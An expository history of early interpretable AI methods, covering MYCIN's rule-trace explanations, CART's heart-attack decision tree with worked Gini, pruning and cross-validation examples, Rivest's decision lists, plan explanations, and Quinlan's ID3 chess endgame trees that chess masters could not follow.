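# Early interpretable methods in AI: decision trees, decision lists and plan explanations

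## What counted as an explanation in early AI

Explainable artificial intelligence is the study of how a computer program can show people the reasons for its output, such as a diagnosis, a classification or a plan. Three of the methods that later writers place near its beginning date from 1984 to 1990. In 1984 the statistician Leo Breiman, with Jerome Friedman, Richard Olshen and Charles Stone, published CART, a procedure that learns decision trees from data. In 1987 Ronald Rivest, a computer scientist at MIT, introduced decision lists, which are ordered series of if-then rules. In 1990 Subbarao Kambhampati described a planner that stored each plan with a "validation structure", a record of why the plan should work.

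By then AI researchers had a working idea of what an explanation was. It came from expert systems, 1970s programs that gave specialist advice by applying rules from human specialists.

### The rule trace in MYCIN

MYCIN, one of the first expert systems, advised doctors on infections and the drugs to treat them. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a history by members of the project, MYCIN's explanations began with a debugging command, added by Edward Shortliffe, that printed the rule under consideration in the programming language LISP. The group then realized that showing a doctor the same rule in English would partly justify the question MYCIN was asking. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned this into two commands, WHY and HOW.

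A MYCIN rule pairs some conditions with a conclusion. Under Rule 009, if an organism is gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) and spherical, there is strongly suggestive evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that it is *Neisseria*. This weight, called a certainty factor, measures how strongly to believe the conclusion when the conditions definitely hold. The program worked backward from a goal. To identify an organism, it tried the rules whose conclusions were about identity. When a rule depended on an unknown fact, finding that fact became a new goal, and the program either tried further rules or asked the doctor. During the consultation, it recorded every goal in a history tree, along with the rules tried for that goal, whether each rule succeeded, and what had blocked the ones that failed.

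The commands WHY and HOW let a user move up and down that tree. *Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, prints part of a session in which MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY. The program displays its current goal, which is to find the category of the organism, and then Rule 037, with the conditions already established (gram-negative, rod-shaped, able to live with or without oxygen) listed separately from the one still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, the rule concludes with a certainty of 0.8 that the organism belongs to the family Enterobacteriaceae. A second WHY moves one level up and shows that Rule 003 uses the category to determine the organism's identity. HOW moves down to the basis for a established condition. When asked how it knows that the organism can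 live with or without oxygen, the program cites Rule 027, which gives that conclusion a certainty of 0.8 and gives 0.2 to the organism being purely anaerobic. For the gram stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question the doctor had answered.

After a MYCIN session, the doctor could ask in ordinary English how the program knew that the organism was *E. coli*. In another example from Scott and colleagues, the reply lists three rules, with cumulative certainties of 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74. It also lists the doctor's own answer, which had given *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3. If the doctor asked why MYCIN had *not* reached some conclusion, the program looked up the rules that would have produced it and reported what had prevented their use.

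These explanations all came from a trace of the computation, which gave no reason to believe the rules. The standard example is a MYCIN rule against prescribing tetracycline to a child under seven. A doctor who asks WHY can see the rule but not the reason for it, which is that tetracycline discolors young children's teeth. William Clancey encountered this problem when he tried to use MYCIN's rules to teach medicine. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, he argued that such rules are condensed versions of underlying disease models, and that only those models can justify them.

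In *Explaining reasoning*, a review of the expert-system work, Southwick (1991) sorted explanations into three kinds, using the example of a car whose engine has died. A reasoning trace shows that the engine spluttered and that a rule connects spluttering with the fuel filter. A strategic explanation gives the order of the search, which began with the fuel system because the symptoms pointed there. A deep explanation describes the mechanism, in which a clogged filter keeps petrol from reaching the carburetor. Southwick wrote of MYCIN-style traces that "shallow rules give shallow explanations". That seems fair as a judgment on teaching but a little harsh given the traces' original purpose, since a specialist who already knows how tetracycline affects teeth may only need to see which rule the program used.

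### Why people wanted to learn the rules

People had to write those rules by hand. Bloomfield, in *Capturing expertise by rule induction*, estimated that drawing out and encoding an expert's knowledge took months of intensive effort. Experts in long interviews often could not state what they knew, and what they left out could matter more than what they said. According to *Medical Heuristic Learning* (2026), this reliance on hand-built knowledge kept many early medical systems from scaling.

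To get around the bottleneck, researchers proposed asking specialists for examples. A specialist who cannot say how to recognize a faulty pump can still sort fifty pumps into faulty and sound, and a program can then look for rules that reproduce the sorting. Quinlan (1986), in *Induction of Decision Trees*, reported that this technology had already worked in several practical applications, and described one such system, ID3. A commercial version, Expert-Ease, took up to about 300 examples with 31 attributes each. Bloomfield cites a stronger claim by Michalski and Chilausky that learned rules could outperform rules from interviews in practical trials.

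One of Bloomfield's tests shows why he was not persuaded that the bottleneck had gone away. He gave Expert-Ease ten points on a plane, each marked "yes" if its two coordinates were equal and "no" otherwise. A person sees this rule at once, but the program's tree fitted the examples and did not represent it. The tree divided the plane into "yes" and "no" regions and gave each new point the answer for its region, whether or not its coordinates were equal.

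Learning also changed what there was to explain. An expert who writes a rule by hand can at least try to defend it, whereas a learned rule comes only from examples and a learning procedure.

### Trees, lists and reasons

Learned models can be described with a few terms, illustrated here by a packing house that sorts tomatoes. An *attribute* is a measured property of a case that a model may test, such as whether a tomato is red. A *classifier* is any function that assigns each case to a class, such as "ship" or "hold". Suppose the packing house ships a tomato only if it is red and firm.

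A *decision tree* is a branching series of tests on attributes that ends in leaves, each with a prediction. One tree for the tomatoes tests softness first and sends soft tomatoes to a leaf marked "hold". It then tests the color of the firm ones, sending red tomatoes to "ship" and green ones to "hold". A *path* is the sequence of tests a case passes through to reach a leaf. A firm green tomato follows the path "not soft, not red" to the leaf "hold".

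Rivest (1987), in *Learning Decision Lists*, works with yes/no attributes, so that a string of ones and zeros describes a case. If the attributes are heavy, red and edible, then 011 stands for something light, red and edible. A *literal* is one such attribute or its negation: "red", or "not red". A *term* is several literals joined by "and", such as "red and not soft". A *decision list* is a series of pairs (f₁, v₁), …, (fᵣ, vᵣ), in which each f is a term and each v is an answer, 0 or 1. For a case x the list returns the vⱼ belonging to the first fⱼ that is true of x. The last f is always true, which makes the last pair a *default rule*. For the tomatoes:

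1. If soft, hold.
2. Otherwise, if red, ship.
3. Otherwise, hold.

The order of the rules affects the result. If the first two were swapped, soft red tomatoes would leave the warehouse. Rivest remarks that the items of a decision list are essentially production rules, the kind of if-then rule from which MYCIN was built. In MYCIN, however, several rules could support one conclusion, as they did for *E. coli*, whereas the first rule that applies in a decision list determines the result.

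A *sufficient reason* for an output is a set of the case's attribute values that guarantees the output whatever the other attributes are. It includes no value that could be dropped without losing that guarantee. For the firm green tomato from earlier, "not red" is a sufficient reason for "hold", because no green tomato ships, soft or firm. "Not soft" is not part of the reason, even though the tree tested softness before reaching the output. A soft green tomato has two sufficient reasons for "hold", "soft" and "not red". *ReasonX* (2026) notes this ambiguity as a general feature of sufficient reasons.

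Let f be the function the model computes, with f = 1 for "ship". *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) defines a sufficient reason for a positive output as a term that is true of the case and is a prime implicant of f. An implicant is a term that guarantees f = 1, and it is prime if removing any literal breaks that guarantee. For a negative output, the same definition applies to the negation of f. Some authors call a sufficient reason an "abductive explanation".

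### Plans and the models behind them

A planning program outputs a *plan*, a set of actions, fully or partly ordered, meant to turn a starting situation into one where the goals hold. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that must carry a block from one place to another. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down.

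A *precondition* is something that must be true before an action can happen. Before this robot moves, its arm must be tucked and its body lowered. An *effect* is what an action makes true or false. After the move, the robot is at the new location and no longer at the old one. If s is the set of facts that hold before an action, then the facts afterward are s, plus whatever the action adds, minus whatever it deletes. The *domain model* describes the actions, the starting situation and the goals that the planner works from. In this example, it includes the requirement that the robot tuck its arm before moving. A planner can check that a plan is correct by tracking the facts in this way from the first action to the last. This check relies on the domain model, so if the model omits the need to lower the body, a plan can pass and the robot can still fall over.

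### Explanations built in and explanations added

A person can, in principle, read a decision tree or decision list directly. Bau (2024), in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, therefore classes decision trees as intrinsically interpretable models and contrasts them with post-hoc interpretation, in which researchers train an opaque model and then try to understand it. One post-hoc technique fits a second, simpler model to the behavior of the first. LIME, a well-known example from 2016, approximates a complicated classifier near a single case with a linear model, which may be useful but did not produce the classifier's answer.

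Sheh and Monteath (2018), in *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis*, classify explanations by where their information comes from. They call an explanation introspective if its information comes from the process that made the decision and keeps its symbolic meaning, as in MYCIN's trace. They also point out that information from this process can be unusable, as with a complete dump of a computer's memory at every instruction.

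An inherently interpretable model has to be readable as well as faithful, and some models are more readable than others. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) reports research interest in the depth of trees and their number of nodes, and adds that larger trees generally predict better on complex tasks. *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations* (2025) describes the interpretability of trees, rule sets and lists as an "accepted belief" that motivated earlier work. This is much weaker than a finding, and experiments are needed to determine how well people can follow such models.

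### Four questions

People have used the word "explanation" for answers to at least four questions: how the program reached a particular output, what the whole model does, why the learner or planner selected a particular model or plan, and whether the model is true of the world. A method can answer one of these questions completely without addressing the others.

MYCIN was best at showing how it had reached a particular output, because its history tree recorded this. It could also explain the whole model, but less fully. A doctor could ask how the program decided that an organism might be *Pseudomonas* and get the relevant rules, plus a summary of what they had in common, such as stain and shape tending to appear together. Like other surveys of the field, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024) calls an explanation of one output "local" and an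 explanation of the whole model "global".

Researchers have given less attention to why the learner settled on one model. In 2018 Sheh and Monteath thought researchers had largely forgotten this question. In their example, a service robot takes the long way around a building and, when asked why, replies that Fred told it to go that way last week. The reply explains where the behavior came from, which a list of the robot's current rules would not show. The matching question for a planner is why it chose this plan over another. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) requires an explanation to let the person verify that the alternative either fails or is no better.

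A rule that people can read may still be false. Bloomfield repeats an example from the researcher John Fox in which a program learns a diagnostic rule from patient records that include age. If every patient has a different age, then age separates the examples perfectly, even though it may have nothing to do with the disease. Anyone can read the resulting tree and trace a patient through it, but it is useless for the next patient. An expert would catch this error, as Bloomfield says, but a more plausible false attribute could slip through, and a rule is not valid just because an expert finds it reasonable.

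### Three separate fields

The three methods came from people working in different fields, not from a shared program. Breiman came from statistics. Rivest worked in learning theory, the study in computer science of which concepts a program can learn from a reasonable number of examples in a reasonable time, and his stated goal was to enlarge that set of concepts. Kambhampati worked on planning, where a record of why a plan is correct helps a program reuse the plan when the problem changes.

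Researchers later grouped decision trees and decision lists as interpretable models, as alternatives to opaque classifiers. Plans were added separately, through the literature on explainable planning. Papers in that literature describe Kambhampati's early work differently, even when he is a co-author. The 2017 paper on the block-carrying robot cites his 1990 work as past research on explaining plans. The 2020 survey mentions work of his from the same year only in passing, as a use of plan structure for reuse and validation "beyond human-AI interaction".

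## The heart-attack tree: how CART grows and prunes a decision tree

In the late 1970s, researchers at the University of California, San Diego Medical Center followed 215 patients after a heart attack. They recorded 19 attributes of each patient during the first 24 hours in hospital, including age, blood pressure and several symptoms, and later noted who had died within 30 days. They wanted a simple test to identify new patients at high risk of an early death. Breiman, Friedman, Olshen and Stone built a decision tree from these records and opened their 1984 book, *Classification and Regression Trees*, with it. Their program's name, CART, is short for the title.

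The tree uses only three of the 19 attributes and has four leaves. A set of lecture slides from the same university, *Decision Trees*, gives the questions and thresholds:

1. Did the patient's systolic blood pressure stay above 91 for the first 24 hours? If not, the patient is at high risk.
2. If it did, is the patient older than 62.5? If not, the patient is not at high risk.
3. If so, does the patient have sinus tachycardia? With it the patient is at high risk, and without it not.

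Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a blood pressure reading. Sinus tachycardia is a fast heartbeat with an otherwise normal rhythm.

A 48-year-old woman whose systolic pressure fell to 85 during her first night in hospital goes straight to a "high risk" leaf, whatever her age or heartbeat. A 70-year-old man whose pressure never dropped below 110 goes through all three questions. He ends at "high risk" if he has sinus tachycardia and at "not high risk" otherwise. If he were 62, his heartbeat would not matter.

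Corrada Bravo and Irizarry (2010), in *Lecture 4*, use the San Diego tree to show that trees are good at representing interactions between attributes. Age matters only for patients whose blood pressure stayed up, and heartbeat only for the older patients among them. Such interactions are hard to describe in a regression model, which in its basic form adds up a separate contribution from each attribute. According to the American Mathematical Society's *How to Grow and Prune a Classification Tree*, the tree's three questions were also more accurate than any other test known at the time.

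CART can label a leaf "high risk" even if seven in ten of its patients lived, because Breiman and his colleagues treated a missed death as worse than a false alarm. After some experimenting, they set the penalties for the two errors at a ratio of 8 to 3. CART gives each leaf the label with the lower expected penalty. If p is the share of patients in a leaf who died, the expected penalty per patient is 8p for "not high risk" and 3(1 − p) for "high risk". CART therefore labels the leaf "high risk" when p exceeds 3/11, or about 27 percent.

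### The book and the programs before it

Breiman was a probability theorist who gave up a tenured post at UCLA and spent 13 years as a consultant. Cutler (2010), in *Remembering Leo Breiman*, traces CART to one of his early consulting problems, identifying types of ship from the peaks in their radar profiles. The number of peaks and their positions changed with the ship's angle to the radar, so the number of measurements varied from case to case. Breiman puzzled over the problem until the idea of a classification tree came to him "out of the blue". He worked on it with Stone, and later with Olshen and Friedman, a particle physicist. They apparently published the work as a book because they doubted that the standard statistics journals would take it.

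Tree programs existed before CART. *Fifty Years of Classification and Regression Trees* (Loh, 2014) starts their history with AID (Automatic Interaction Detection), which Morgan and Sonquist published in 1963. AID predicted a number, such as a household's spending. It split the cases into two groups so as to minimize the total squared distance between each value and its group's average, then split each group again in the same way. It stopped when the best split reduced that total too little. In 1972 Messenger and Mandell extended the idea to predicting classes with THAID, which chose the split that put the most cases into a group where their own class was the most common.

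Statisticians were skeptical of AID at first. Einhorn showed by simulation in 1972 that it could severely overfit, fitting chance patterns in its data that would not recur in new cases. Bishop and colleagues complained in 1975 that it ignored sampling variability. Loh credits CART with reviving interest in trees.

CART kept the step-by-step search of AID and THAID. Loh's *A Brief History of Classification and Regression Trees* lists six additions: pruning in place of stopping rules, cross-validation to choose among the pruned trees, support for unequal error penalties and class frequencies, substitute splits for missing values, importance scores, and splits on weighted sums of attributes.

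### Choosing a split

CART starts with all the cases at the top of the tree, the root, and looks for the yes/no question that best separates the classes. For a numerical attribute, the question is whether its value is at most some threshold c. Amin Elseramegy (1985), in *CART Program*, a master's thesis on one of the first released versions, explains that each c lies halfway between two neighboring values in the data, which would explain an age threshold of 62.5. For an attribute without a natural order, such as color, the question is whether the value is in a particular subset, such as red or blue.

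CART tries every such question, which is possible because there are only finitely many. Among 215 patients, a numerical attribute has at most 215 different values and so allows at most 214 thresholds. Nineteen attributes therefore give at most 4,066 questions at the root, and fewer if some are yes/no attributes, which allow one question each.

To compare the questions it needs a measure of how mixed a group is. The usual choice is the Gini index. If p(j|t) is the share of cases at node t that belong to class j, then the index is

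i(t) = 1 − Σⱼ p(j|t)²

This is the chance that two cases drawn at random from the node, with replacement, belong to different classes. It is 0 when all cases belong to one class and highest when the classes are equally common. For a split that sends a share p_L of the cases left and p_R right, the improvement is

Δi = i(t) − p_L · i(t_L) − p_R · i(t_R)

CART picks the question with the largest Δi. Ten invented patients are enough to do this by hand:

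| Patient | Lowest systolic pressure | Age | Within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78 | 64 | died |
| B | 85 | 58 | died |
| C | 89 | 68 | died |
| D | 93 | 49 | survived |
| E | 104 | 61 | survived |
| F | 110 | 55 | survived |
| G | 118 | 71 | died |
| H | 125 | 74 | survived |
| I | 132 | 45 | survived |
| J | 140 | 60 | survived |

Four of the ten died, so the Gini index at the root is 1 − 0.4² − 0.6² = 0.48. Each of the two attributes has ten different values and therefore nine possible thresholds, which makes 18 possible questions in total.

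The best threshold for blood pressure is 91, halfway between the readings of patients C and D. The three patients at or below it all died, so their group has an index of 0. One of the seven patients above it died, so their group has an index of 1 − (1/7)² − (6/7)² = 0.245. The weighted average is 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 0.245 = 0.171, and the improvement is 0.48 − 0.171 = 0.309.

The best threshold for age is 62.5. One of the six younger patients died (index 0.278), as did three of the four older ones (index 0.375). The weighted average is 0.317, an improvement of 0.163. Splitting on blood pressure gives a larger improvement, so CART does that instead.

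It then repeats the search within each group. The low-pressure patients all died, so their group needs no further split. Among the other seven, the best question is about age, but the threshold is now 66, halfway between the ages of E and G, because A and C, who were 64 and 68, are in the other branch. A threshold deep in a tree depends on which cases the earlier splits removed.

CART's search is "greedy" because it takes the best split available at each node and never reconsiders it. Researchers have since found ways to optimize a whole tree at once.

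THAID in effect chose the split that leaves the fewest errors, but the 1984 book gives an example against this rule. In a scaled-down version, a node holds 40 patients who died and 40 who survived. One split produces a group with 30 deaths and 10 survivors and another with 10 deaths and 30 survivors. A second split produces a group with 20 deaths and 40 survivors and another with 20 deaths and no survivors. Both splits misclassify 20 of the 80 patients, so they tie on errors. But the second puts a quarter of the patients in a group that needs no further splitting, and such splits often lead to better trees. Its Gini index is also better, at 0.333 against 0.375 for the first split, where lower is better.

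### Growing too far and cutting back

Deciding when to stop splitting was harder. AID's rule was to stop when no split brought much improvement, but this can fail because a split that brings no improvement sometimes makes a very good one possible. Suppose a tree must predict whether a bolt fits a nut. Each is either metric or imperial, all four combinations are equally common, and the two fit only if they are the same kind. Splitting the pairs by bolt type or by nut type alone leaves half of each group fitting, so the Gini index does not improve. AID's rule would therefore stop before the first split, even though splitting by bolt type and then by nut type separates the pairs perfectly.

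Breiman and Friedman later recalled spending almost two years on stopping rules, testing each one on hundreds of simulated data sets. The group eventually abandoned these rules, so CART keeps splitting until every leaf contains a single class and then prunes the tree.

The fully grown tree makes no errors on the cases it learned from, but some of its leaves exist only to accommodate one or two odd cases. To decide which branches to remove, CART charges a price α for every leaf. The cost-complexity of a tree T is

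R_α(T) = R(T) + α × (number of leaves)

where R(T) is its error rate, or average cost of errors, on the data it learned from. At α = 0 leaves are free and the fully grown tree cannot lose. As α rises, smaller trees win.

Consider a node t with a branch below it, T_t, that has L leaves. Keeping the branch costs R(T_t) + αL. Replacing it with a single leaf costs R(t) + α. The two are equal when

α = (R(t) − R(T_t)) / (L − 1)

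which is the error that the cut adds for each leaf it saves. The node with the smallest such value is the weakest link. CART cuts there, recalculates the values for the tree that remains, and cuts again, until nothing is left but the root. It can be proved that this sequence contains, for every value of α, the smallest tree with the lowest cost-complexity. CART therefore never has to compare all the possible ways of pruning a large tree, of which there may be a huge number.

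A tree in Loh's 2014 review has three leaves, few enough to prune by hand. It sorts 150 irises, 50 from each of three species, by the size of their petals. Flowers with petals shorter than 2.45 cm go to a leaf for *setosa* (50 flowers, none misclassified). Of the rest, those with petals narrower than 1.75 cm go to a leaf for *versicolor* (54 flowers, 5 misclassified) and the others go to a leaf for *virginica* (46 flowers, 1 misclassified). The tree therefore misclassifies 6 of the 150 flowers, an error rate of 4 percent.

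Undoing the split on width would leave 100 flowers in one leaf, half of them misclassified. This would raise the errors from 6 to 50 and remove one leaf, so the value for that node is 44/150 = 0.293. Cutting at the root would raise the errors from 6 to 100 and remove two leaves, which gives 94/300 = 0.313. The split on width is therefore the weakest link. After it is removed, cutting at the root adds another 50 errors and removes one leaf, which gives 50/150 = 0.333. Of these trees, the one with three leaves is best until α reaches 0.293, the one with two leaves is best between 0.293 and 0.333, and the root alone is best above that.

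By comparison, a split that corrects the classification of only one flower has a value of 1/150, or about 0.007. The fully grown iris tree has several small leaves where *versicolor* and *virginica* overlap, and pruning removes these first.

### Choosing the size

Pruning produces a series of trees, and one must still be chosen. Error rates on the original data can't guide the choice, because the largest tree always looks best. With plenty of data, some cases could be set aside for testing, but that is wasteful with only 215 patients. Breiman and Stone's solution, worked out by the mid-1970s, was cross-validation.

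The book recommends about ten rounds. For the San Diego data, CART divides the patients at random into ten groups of 21 or 22. In each round it sets one group aside, grows and prunes a tree on the other nine, and counts the errors that each pruned version makes on the held-out group. After ten rounds, every patient has been a test case once, for trees grown without that patient's record. CART adds up the errors for each value of α and uses the value with the lowest total to prune the tree grown from all 215 patients. It uses the ten temporary trees only to choose α, so they are not part of the result that people read.

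The correction can be sizable even for a small tree. *Example of CART® Classification*, from the documentation for the statistics package Minitab, builds a tree with seven leaves using data on 303 patients, 139 of whom had heart disease. One measure of the tree's accuracy is how often it gives a randomly chosen patient with the disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. The figure is 0.886 on the data used to build the tree, but 0.820 under ten-fold cross-validation.

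Cross-validated error is an estimate, and trees of very different sizes may have nearly equal estimates. The 1984 book therefore offers the one-standard-error rule, which selects the smallest tree whose cross-validated error is within one standard error of the lowest. Suppose the best tree for 215 patients had eleven leaves and an error rate of 20 percent. Its standard error would be about √(0.2 × 0.8 / 215), or 2.7 percentage points, so the rule would allow any tree with an error rate up to 22.7 percent. If a tree with four leaves had an error rate of 22 percent, the rule would select it over the one with eleven. The smaller tree is easier to read, and the data could not reliably show which of the two was more accurate.

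### Missing measurements and masked attributes

If a patient's hospital record has no blood pressure reading, the tree's first question can't be answered. For each split, CART therefore finds surrogate splits, which are questions about other attributes that send the cases the same way as often as possible. When the original attribute is missing, CART uses the best surrogate available.

Suppose we also knew the ten invented patients' mean arterial pressure, the average over the whole heartbeat, and a threshold of 60 separated A and B from everyone else. A split at that threshold would agree with the split on systolic pressure for nine of the ten patients, all except C, so it would make a good surrogate.

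Mean pressure would also have made a decent first split. The two patients below the threshold both died, as did two of the eight above it, so the improvement is 0.48 − 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.18, slightly better than the best question about age. But mean pressure would probably never appear in the tree, because once CART has split on systolic pressure, A and B are already split off and a further split on mean pressure would add little. Someone who saw only systolic pressure and age in the finished tree might conclude that mean pressure has nothing to do with survival.

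Doyle had made this objection to AID in 1973. When two attributes are highly correlated, one can keep the other out of the tree, so readers may draw false conclusions about which attributes matter. The problem became known as masking.

Breiman and his colleagues addressed this problem with a score for variable importance. At each node, CART credits every attribute with the improvement that its surrogate split would have brought, whether or not CART used the attribute there. An attribute's score is the sum of these credits over the tree. In the example, mean pressure gets 0.18 at the root, although it doesn't appear in the diagram. The scores partly solve the problem, provided that people look at them as well as the tree.

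The scores also inherit a bias from the search, because an attribute that allows more splits has more chances to look good by luck. The 1984 book acknowledged this, and Loh has spent much of his career on methods that avoid it. An unordered attribute with m values allows 2^(m−1) − 1 splits. One of Loh's examples uses 428 cars to predict whether a model has front-wheel, rear-wheel or four-wheel drive. One of the attributes is the make, which has 38 values and so allows about 137 billion splits. A free version of CART called rpart took 22 hours of computing time and produced a tree that splits on make five times, including at the root. Loh's own method, GUIDE, took a quarter of a second and split first on the type of vehicle. Make does carry real information about drive (Subaru is an obvious case), so luck need not explain all five splits. But with so many possible splits and only 428 cars,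 some will look good by chance.

### What a reader can learn from the tree

A patient's path through the San Diego tree clearly shows how the tree reached its output. Sheh and Monteath distinguish between naming the attributes that affected a decision and showing how the model used them, and they give decision trees as an example of a model that can do the latter. But as with the firm green tomato, the output may not have depended on every test along the path.

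The whole model is just as easy to understand because it fits in one sentence: patients are at high risk if their pressure fell to 91 or below, or if they are over 62.5 and have sinus tachycardia. Much of this simplicity comes from the data, as some very simple relations produce large trees.

Suppose that patients died exactly when their pulse, in beats per minute, was higher than their systolic pressure. Doctors do compare these numbers, using a ratio called the shock index. On a graph with pressure as x and pulse as y, the boundary between the two classes is the diagonal line y = x. Each of CART's ordinary questions tests only one attribute, so the tree can split the graph only along vertical and horizontal lines and has to approximate the diagonal with a staircase.

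If both attributes are rescaled to run from 0 to 1 and the cases are spread evenly over the square, a tree can approximate the diagonal with a staircase. It cuts the square into n vertical strips of equal width and splits each strip horizontally at the height where the diagonal crosses the middle of the strip. This tree has 2n leaves. In each strip it misclassifies two small triangles with a combined area of 1/(4n²), so its total error is 1/(4n). Ten leaves give an error of 5 percent, and getting down to 1 percent takes fifty. Someone reading the fifty-leaf tree would find dozens of thresholds and could easily miss that they all come from one comparison. Bloomfield's test of Expert-Ease on points with equal coordinates ran into a similar difficulty.

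A weighted sum of several attributes causes the same trouble, and Corrada Bravo and Irizarry warn that such additive relations become "a mess" in a binary tree. CART can search for splits on weighted sums, so a single test of whether y − x is greater than 0 would replace the whole staircase. A split on two attributes with equal weights is easy to read, but one on six attributes with weights such as 0.37 and −1.42 would probably be no easier to follow than the regression models that trees were supposed to improve on.

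The tree diagram does not show why CART chose this tree. The reasons are in the computation, which includes the second- and third-best questions at each node, the improvements they offered, the surrogates, and the cross-validated error of each pruned tree. Sheh and Monteath point out that a program can keep such information from training and use it in its explanations. This would be useful for the San Diego tree because it could show whether another question was nearly chosen at the root. If so, a slightly different group of patients could have produced a quite different tree. Even a full record would give only statistical reasons. It could show that a threshold of 91 separated these patients best, but not why low blood pressure is dangerous.

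### Dividing lines and causes

The tree can't establish why patients die, though people are tempted to read it that way. Amin Elseramegy's thesis gives the designers' second goal, after accurate prediction, as finding out which attributes or interactions "drive the phenomenon". The American Mathematical Society's article infers from the tree's three questions that these factors play an important role in determining a patient's chance of surviving. The tree doesn't support that claim if "determining" means causing.

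CART chose each question for how well it separated the patients who died from those who survived, and an attribute can do that without affecting survival. After a heart attack, a fast pulse is often the body's response to a heart that pumps too little blood. In that case the weak heart causes both the fast pulse and the danger, and a drug that only slowed the pulse would move the patient to the "not high risk" leaf without making them any safer. The tree also can't show that the 16 attributes it leaves out are unimportant, because of masking.

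The exact thresholds mean even less, since the body doesn't change abruptly at a pressure of 91 or at age 62.5. In the ten-patient example, the threshold was 91 because that is halfway between C's lowest pressure of 89 and D's of 93, and no other patient was in between. Adding a patient who died with a lowest pressure of 90 would have moved it to 91.5.

The tree can still help a hospital decide which patients to watch closely, because an attribute that is only a symptom can be a good predictor. Using the tree to choose a treatment, however, can lead to mistakes. Marshall (2001), in *The use of classification and regression trees in clinical epidemiology*, argued that tree methods have limitations for identifying groups of patients, even though they seem close to the way doctors reason. That resemblance may well make people more likely to read the tree causally, because a doctor who asks about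 blood pressure first usually has a medical reason for doing so.

A second tree from emergency medicine shows how readers can misread a leaf even when its numbers are right. *An Introduction to Recursive Partitioning*, the report that accompanied rpart, uses data from Stanford on 168 people whose hearts had stopped and whom paramedics tried to revive on the spot. The paramedics revived 24 of them. The first split is on the heart rhythm that the paramedics found on arrival. They revived 22 of the 35 patients who had one of two rhythms that an electric shock can often correct, and 2 of the other 133. A leaf further down contains 100 patients, none of whom the paramedics revived, but these were not necessarily hopeless cases. Hospitals later resuscitated some of the patients whom paramedics had failed to revive, which is why the researchers wanted to identify such patients early.

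## Chess endgame trees that were correct but that experts could not follow

Anyone can read the San Diego tree, but measuring how often it is right requires data from more patients. Trees for chess endgames, the last stage of a game when few pieces remain, are easier to check. A computer can work out the correct result of every possible position, and researchers can compare a learned tree's answers with those results. In the late 1970s, they began to produce endgame trees that made no errors, but chess masters could not follow them.

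In 1978 Donald Michie, an AI researcher from Edinburgh, gave students in his graduate course at Stanford a programming exercise about a chess endgame. White has a king and a rook, Black has a king and a knight, and it is Black's turn. The program had to decide from the pattern of the pieces, without trying out moves, whether Black was lost in two ply (one move by each player), meaning that White could capture the knight or give checkmate on the next move, whatever Black did. Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, recalls that Ross Quinlan, a visitor from Sydney, tried the exercise too. Quinlan had once assisted the psychologist Earl Hunt, whose Concept Learning System built decision trees from examples in the 1960s. He extended Hunt's method into ID3.

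ID3 starts with a random sample of the cases, called the window, and builds a tree that classifies all of them correctly. It then tests this tree on the remaining cases, adds some of the cases it misclassifies to the window, and builds a new tree from scratch. Quinlan reports that ID3 found correct trees in a few rounds for up to 30,000 cases with as many as 50 attributes. Michie remarks that discarding the old tree each time shocked many people, because people prefer to patch their theories.

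### Choosing a question by information

Where CART uses the Gini index, ID3 measures the information, in bits, that it takes on average to specify a case's class. One bit is the answer to a yes/no question whose two answers are equally likely. For a group with p cases of one class and n of the other, the measure is

I(p, n) = −(p/(p+n)) · log₂(p/(p+n)) − (n/(p+n)) · log₂(n/(p+n))

This is 0 if all the cases belong to one class and 1 if the classes are equally common. An attribute A divides the group into smaller groups, one for each of its values, with pᵢ and nᵢ cases of the two classes. The information gain is the drop in the average number of bits still needed:

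gain(A) = I(p, n) − Σᵢ ((pᵢ + nᵢ)/(p + n)) · I(pᵢ, nᵢ)

Quinlan's example has 14 Saturday mornings, nine of them suitable for some unnamed activity and five unsuitable, so I(9, 5) = 0.940 bits. Dividing them by the weather outlook gives three groups:

| Outlook | Suitable | Unsuitable | Bits still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunny | 2 | 3 | 0.971 |
| Overcast | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Rain | 3 | 2 | 0.971 |

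The weighted average is 0.694 bits, and the gain for outlook is 0.246 bits. The gain is 0.151 bits for humidity, 0.048 for wind and 0.029 for temperature, so ID3 puts outlook at the top of the tree.

CART would also start with outlook, but it allows only two branches. Its best split separates overcast mornings from all the others and lowers the Gini index from 0.459 to 0.357, while a split on humidity lowers it to 0.367. The Gini index and ID3's information measure differ most for groups that are nearly pure. If nine cases in ten belong to one class, the Gini index is 36 percent of its maximum (0.18), while the information measure is 47 percent of its maximum (0.469). A few stray cases in such a group therefore count for relatively more in ID3.

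### A tree that masters could not read

Quinlan then tried a harder version of the exercise, in which the knight's side is lost in three ply. White now moves first and needs a move after which Black can't avoid losing the knight or being mated. Michie says masters took up to half a minute over such a position and occasionally got it wrong.

Quinlan worked out 49 yes/no attributes for this problem. They reduced 1.4 million positions to 715 different descriptions, from which ID3 built a tree with 177 nodes in 34 seconds. The tree classified every position correctly and ran five times faster than Quinlan's best hand-written search program, which had taken him months to write. When he trained ID3 on only a fifth of the descriptions, its trees classified over 84 percent of the others correctly, which showed that it had found real regularities.

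But when chess masters saw the full tree, they could not understand any of it. Michie called it "just a total blackout". He told the story in a 1984 talk and again in a 1986 paper, which Quinlan later cited. Michie's group had the same experience with other endgames, as did industrial colleagues working on circuit-board faults and process control.

Michie concluded that experts must be able to understand learned rules and check them mentally. Gaines, in *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, quotes a later version of this criterion from Quinlan, who agreed with it. In this version, a concept must be correct and computable, and a person must also be able to absorb and use it. The rook-and-knight tree did not count as knowledge by that standard.

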